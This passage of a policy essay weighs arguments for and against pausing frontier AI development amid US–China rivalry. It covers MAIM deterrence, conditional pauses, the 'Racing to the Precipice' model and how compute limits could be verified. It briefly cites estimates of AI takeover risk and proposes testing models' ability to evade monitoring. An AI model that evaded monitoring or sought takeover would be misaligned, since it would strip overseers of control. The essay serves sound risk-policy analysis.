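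This objection is much weaker against the weapons the book mostly discusses. A targeting program or a drone swarm that reliably follows orders can deter an enemy as other weapons do. Tegmark counts today's military AI as "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific tasks, and he wants countries to develop it at full speed under national safety standards. A reader could therefore support most of the defence programme in *The Technological Republic* and still want a halt to superintelligence. In practice, tool AI and superintelligence are hard to separate, because the armed forces increasingly use the same general-purpose models that developers are trying to make superintelligent.

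Tegmark proposes quantitative safety standards for AI, like those regulators already apply in other industries. He notes that a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and would ask the developer of an AGI for a comparable guarantee. The standards would cover development as well as release for the most dangerous systems. He expects countries to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to harmonise them only later. That seems optimistic, because an unsafe medicine mainly harms patients in the country that approves it, while a country that holds back on AGI may worry about what a rival will do with one.

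*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper published the month after the book, also begins with deterrence but reaches a different conclusion from Karp and Zamiska. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance has its project sabotaged by rivals, at first perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing datacentres. Each state expects this and so has a reason not to make such a bid. The three believe that sabotage of this kind is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

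On this view, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because rivals could see the enormous datacentres it needed, would treat it as a bid for dominance and would try to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors still want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. They could support much of what Karp and Zamiska want for the Pentagon. The book's demand for "exclusive control" of the best battlefield AI is harder to reconcile with their argument, because a rival might act before it knew whether America planned to go further.

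In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM it must strike before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is. If it guesses wrong, it may bomb a harmless datacentre or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* holds that the threat of sabotage may slow AI but not halt it, and could lead to military escalation. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. Even so, the MAIM paper shows that someone can take Chinese power seriously, believe in deterrence and still oppose a race to superintelligence.

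### Who would have to stop

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines "capability restraint" as the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats it as one of the things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to assess risk. Proposals for a pause differ widely in who would have to show this restraint.

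The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The statement proposes this goal for the whole world but does not specify how to achieve it. It does not ask anyone to give up existing models or military software.

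MIRI supplied much more detail the following month in a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current applications. The draft assumes that the parties do not trust each other and relies heavily on verification. MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

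The book's warning about rivals who carry on does not address either proposal, because both would bind the rivals too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this misunderstanding in an imaginary dialogue, where a supporter proposes that America and China both pause training and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter admits there are better objections, such as that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat.

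At a *New York Times* conference in November 2026, Hendrycks went further than he had in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Companies could use the pause to make those models more reliable and secure and to help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and a blunter intervention was now needed. He was speaking about what politicians in Washington could do, so his proposal is more open than a treaty to the objection that China would continue.

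Hodak, who was on the same panel, said enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for the largest runs, which need datacentres that a government can find without watching ordinary citizens. His concern becomes more serious if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on much less hardware.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, wants AI labs to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the labs could then not risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an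 AI takeover in that year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He has recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gave these views as a private citizen in an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

Christiano sees the rivalry with China as part of the reason to pause now. He shares Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese spies, and if both men are right, America loses less by waiting than *The Technological Republic* suggests. The argument depends on how bad security is, so by Christiano's reasoning a lab that could keep its secrets would have less reason to pause.

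### Stopping alone, and stopping on a condition

The claim that stopping means losing does apply to a unilateral pause, and some people far more afraid of AI than Karp agree with it. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, coined the acronym SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries must stop whether or not they expect others to continue. He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use that time for alignment research, with help from nearly superintelligent AI systems, and release their own at the last possible moment. This plan depends on a lead that those companies would not have if they had already stopped alone.

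The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks this is more or less what the nationalists want. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) points out that Plan C and an openly domineering race both have "the good guys" accelerate now and do the good things later. Alexander had earlier distinguished evidence and logic, which work better for people who are right, from violence, which works equally well for everyone. Buterin uses this distinction against him because he thinks a race is much closer to violence. The same objection applies to *The Technological Republic*, since a Chinese strategist equally sure of China's virtue could use the book's reasoning almost unchanged.

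Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause first, but says that no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with an imaginary world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One state secretly builds an arsenal to threaten extinction and seize power, and another builds its own to get there first. Pace doubts that anyone should reward the second state. Alexander's comparison works if the owner can keep the weapon safely unused, and Pace's works if building it is itself the danger, so they disagree about how likely the more careful developer is to keep control.

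In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. He accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could hurt Plan C, but expects reasonable forms to help it on balance.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its frontier training runs, and perhaps to its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would set the terms of the halt itself and move the staff to alignment and product work. If other developers did not follow, it would resume training.

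That condition limits what the company can lose. Suppose it is nine months ahead and waits two months for an answer. Even if its rivals make full use of those two months, it resumes with a seven-month lead. The condition also changes the rivals' choice. They could overtake a competitor that stopped for good, but a conditional stop leaves them only a shared pause or the race they already had. Let B be the value of a shared pause, C the loss from the delay and q the chance that the others join. The attempt is worthwhile if qB is greater than (1 − q)C. If C is a tenth of B, a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough.

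These figures apply only if the company can tell whether the others have joined. Irving admits that this is difficult, and argues that a conditional pause is not always easier to obtain than a simple one, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. Companies seldom act on such evidence. A rival might announce a pause and keep working in secret, or negotiate for months about what counts as a pause. The company might also resume too early because its investors would press it to.

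Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. They emphasize an agreement because they think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei's slower pace would use up part of that lead without needing China's consent, but by their estimate it could not provide enough time.

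Karp and Zamiska's objection to a halt does not work against a pause of this kind unless they also show that a few months could decide the contest, or that China could pretend to comply for long enough to get ahead.

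## What the evidence says about China's course, the value of a lead and verification

Karp and Zamiska's claim that adversaries will not pause covers both arming forces with AI and trying to build superintelligence, which China may treat quite differently. Their case for AI weapons depends only on China doing the first. Their case against halting the training of more capable models also depends on China doing the second, or at least on some evidence that it would start if America stopped. *Against racing to AGI* lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, including that some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to. The case for a treaty depends on whether China would sign one and keep it.

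### Weapons and superintelligence in Chinese policy

The evidence on weapons supports the book. Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, and nothing suggests it would stop this work unilaterally.

The evidence on superintelligence is much weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputed the idea of a US–China race in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the strong versions of the story circulate almost only in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

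In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. They think Beijing instead wants firms to adopt existing AI, and its AI+ Initiative pushes them to do so as part of a move away from low-cost exports. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recalls that a US congressional commission openly called for an American one in 2024.

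The best evidence against them comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual aim. The state is also involved. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both are as consistent with a plan to build a strong AI industry as with a plan to build superintelligence.

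The article is also from 2025, and AI has advanced much faster since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese leaders might change their minds if they saw America racing.

Washington has reasons to believe in an AI race with China whether or not one exists. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This incentive explains why the claim of a race spread, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

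China's ability to overtake America matters as well as its intentions. Amodei estimated in November that Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated in January that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. How large a gap in ability this represents depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. If China stays seven months behind while progress speeds up, it falls further behind in ability.

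But followers can also learn from the leader. An article in Lawfare points out that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, or distil them by training new models on the output of existing ones. Racing ahead therefore often speeds up competitors. During a pause, Chinese developers could close much of the gap by learning from the leader, but to take the lead they would then have to make new discoveries themselves. A pause of a few months is therefore much less risky for America than one of several years.

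Americans have misjudged a race before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many feared a "missile gap", and early in 1960 American intelligence projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets later built a huge force of their own.

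Satellite images can help show where China puts its scarce AI chips, though they cannot directly show whether it intends to build superintelligence. A government trying to build superintelligence first would probably concentrate its chips in one or two laboratories, restrict what its researchers publish, and accept slower adoption of AI elsewhere. If Beijing keeps spreading its chips across the economy, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account will look much stronger.

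### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts on the subject in Geneva in 2024. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

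The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

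The most specific commitment came a day later, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). That wording would still allow autonomy in minor actions, which might include a drone swarm attacking a few vehicles.

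Very little of this is in writing. China's official account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. The White House did publish the commitment two years earlier, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

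Xi's support for safeguards is only modest evidence that he would accept a pause, because the leader of a country that is behind gains when the front-runner slows down, whatever he thinks of the danger. Still, his willingness to discuss limits does not fit Karp and Zamiska's picture of adversaries who only exploit hesitation. An offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese datacentres would be much stronger evidence of his intentions than another call for human control.

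### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments depend on the claim that a lead makes AI safer, while their critics stress that hostility makes developers cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which both a lead and hostility affect safety.

Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

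Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads in capability by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected value from winning is also about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower will not overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

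| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

In the second row, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could win by lowering its own level to 0.3, and winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by lowering its safety level.

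Both sides can find support in the model. The risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to lead, so doubling the lead reduces it exactly as much as halving the enmity. But some policies change both. If export controls raised America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent, as the last row shows. Nobody knows the real values, so the model can't show whether the controls are worthwhile, but anyone who defends them on safety grounds should consider how they affect relations with China.

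The lead that matters in the model is the one over the nearest rival. For a leading American company, that rival is usually another American company a few months behind, so a lead over China adds little safety unless the American companies also stop racing each other. Extra competitors raise the risk further. If e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 80 per cent with two teams and 90 per cent with five.

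Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safer when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. In the same two-team example, the risk drops from 80 to 70 per cent. This is a problem for plans that ask developers to publish their progress, because competitors will read the figures too. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is more favourable to such plans. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own only when small leads are likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

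Several assumptions of the 2013 model may not hold. It assumes that the leader always uses its whole lead to improve safety, but a real company might use it to make profits. It assumes that both teams know the size of the lead, although AI capability is far harder to measure than missiles are to count. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a careless laboratory in second place could cause one too. The model also assumes that safety improves at a steady rate as a team gives up speed. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, another six months may improve safety hardly at all.

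*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would harm a developer whether it waited or raced, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its choice. Since coming first still brings an advantage, each developer races however large the catastrophe would be. This result depends on developers thinking they cannot much reduce the overall risk by holding back, which is more plausible for one of ten companies than for one of two superpowers.

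Evidence from inside the companies could test whether a lead improves safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A clear improvement in oversight during a delay such as Anthropic's current one would support Amodei's case, while no change would mean the company had gained time without improving safety.

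### Counting chips and inspecting datacentres

A treaty on superintelligence needs verification that can catch cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. The last stage of Amodei's plan needs such verification too. It also matters for Karp's position, because he has said he would pause if there were no adversaries.

Most verification proposals start with chips, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory, and inspectors could later confirm where it is. Timing a chip's replies to signals from nearby servers can also help to prove its location, since a long delay shows that it is further away than its owner says. But many chips are already outside any such system. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several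 hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, so a registry would need Beijing's cooperation.

Inspectors can find very large datacentres by their construction, cooling and electricity demand. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because developers use similar hardware to train a new model and to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could require a developer to save sealed records at intervals during training, then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to check the records. Developers would worry about theft, because anyone who can examine a training run closely might copy the model.

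In November 2026 the forecasters Dean and Larsen proposed a system of this kind for a slowdown among companies, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log all its computing work by type and publish each type's share of the total. In their example, the share for research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That might be good enough for companies that allow auditors in, but a secret government datacentre would not appear in the logs.

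Baker and colleagues judged in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A state would then have to defeat several systems at once to cheat. But developers have yet to build or seriously test many of these tools, so a treaty signed now would have to begin with cruder checks.

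### Training below the threshold

Limits on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, are attractive because inspectors can estimate the total from which chips were used and how long they ran. Such limits work best if dangerous models need far more compute than ordinary ones.

Pretraining data from Anthropic has weakened that assumption. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the data on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for its reporting rules. A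 treaty with that threshold would not have covered most of the year's Claude models.

To detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors might have to find a cluster of roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This assumes that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and that the run lasts 100 days. The cluster would draw perhaps 40 megawatts, as many ordinary datacentres do. The median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone is almost five times the number needed. If better algorithms cut the compute required by two thirds, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough.

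On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan was describing most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Negotiators could also set a lower limit. MIRI's draft treaty forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times less, but about 290 H100s could do that much in 100 days. Inspectors would then have to track very small groups of chips, which comes closer to the surveillance that Hodak warned about.

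Another option is to limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each laboratory adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross them only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reports. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather test models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and AI's role in building new AI, and also have independent evaluators inside the company. Such tests would measure the danger better than compute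 does, but China and America would have to let each other's evaluators, or ones they both trust, into their best laboratories.

The most useful evidence would come from a trial. The two governments could each declare a few datacentres, let inspectors try to work out what the chips were doing, and have a separate team try to hide training runs from them. If the inspectors found nearly all the hidden runs, the objection that China would cheat would be much weaker.

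### Weapons that differ only in their software

A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to check. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can look identical to one that does not, and its owner can remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave. Many factories can make small drones, and the drones don't need a large datacentre to run their software. Armies have a strong reason to use autonomy in battle, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

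A treaty could limit the number and range of large drones, much as arms-control treaties have limited missiles, and inspectors could count the drones. To confirm that a person approved every attack, inspectors would need the weapon's code and records of its use, which no army is likely to show a rival. An agreement without good checks offers weak protection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then ran a vast secret programme to make biological weapons.

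Karp and Zamiska therefore have a much better case against relying on a ban on autonomous weapons than against a pause in training the largest models. China is clearly pursuing military AI, and neither country could easily tell whether the other had kept a promise to leave humans in charge of it. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement has this problem. If both governments wrote it down, defined a "major" military action and agreed to explain any suspicious incident, they could reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but each would still have to plan for possible cheating by the other.
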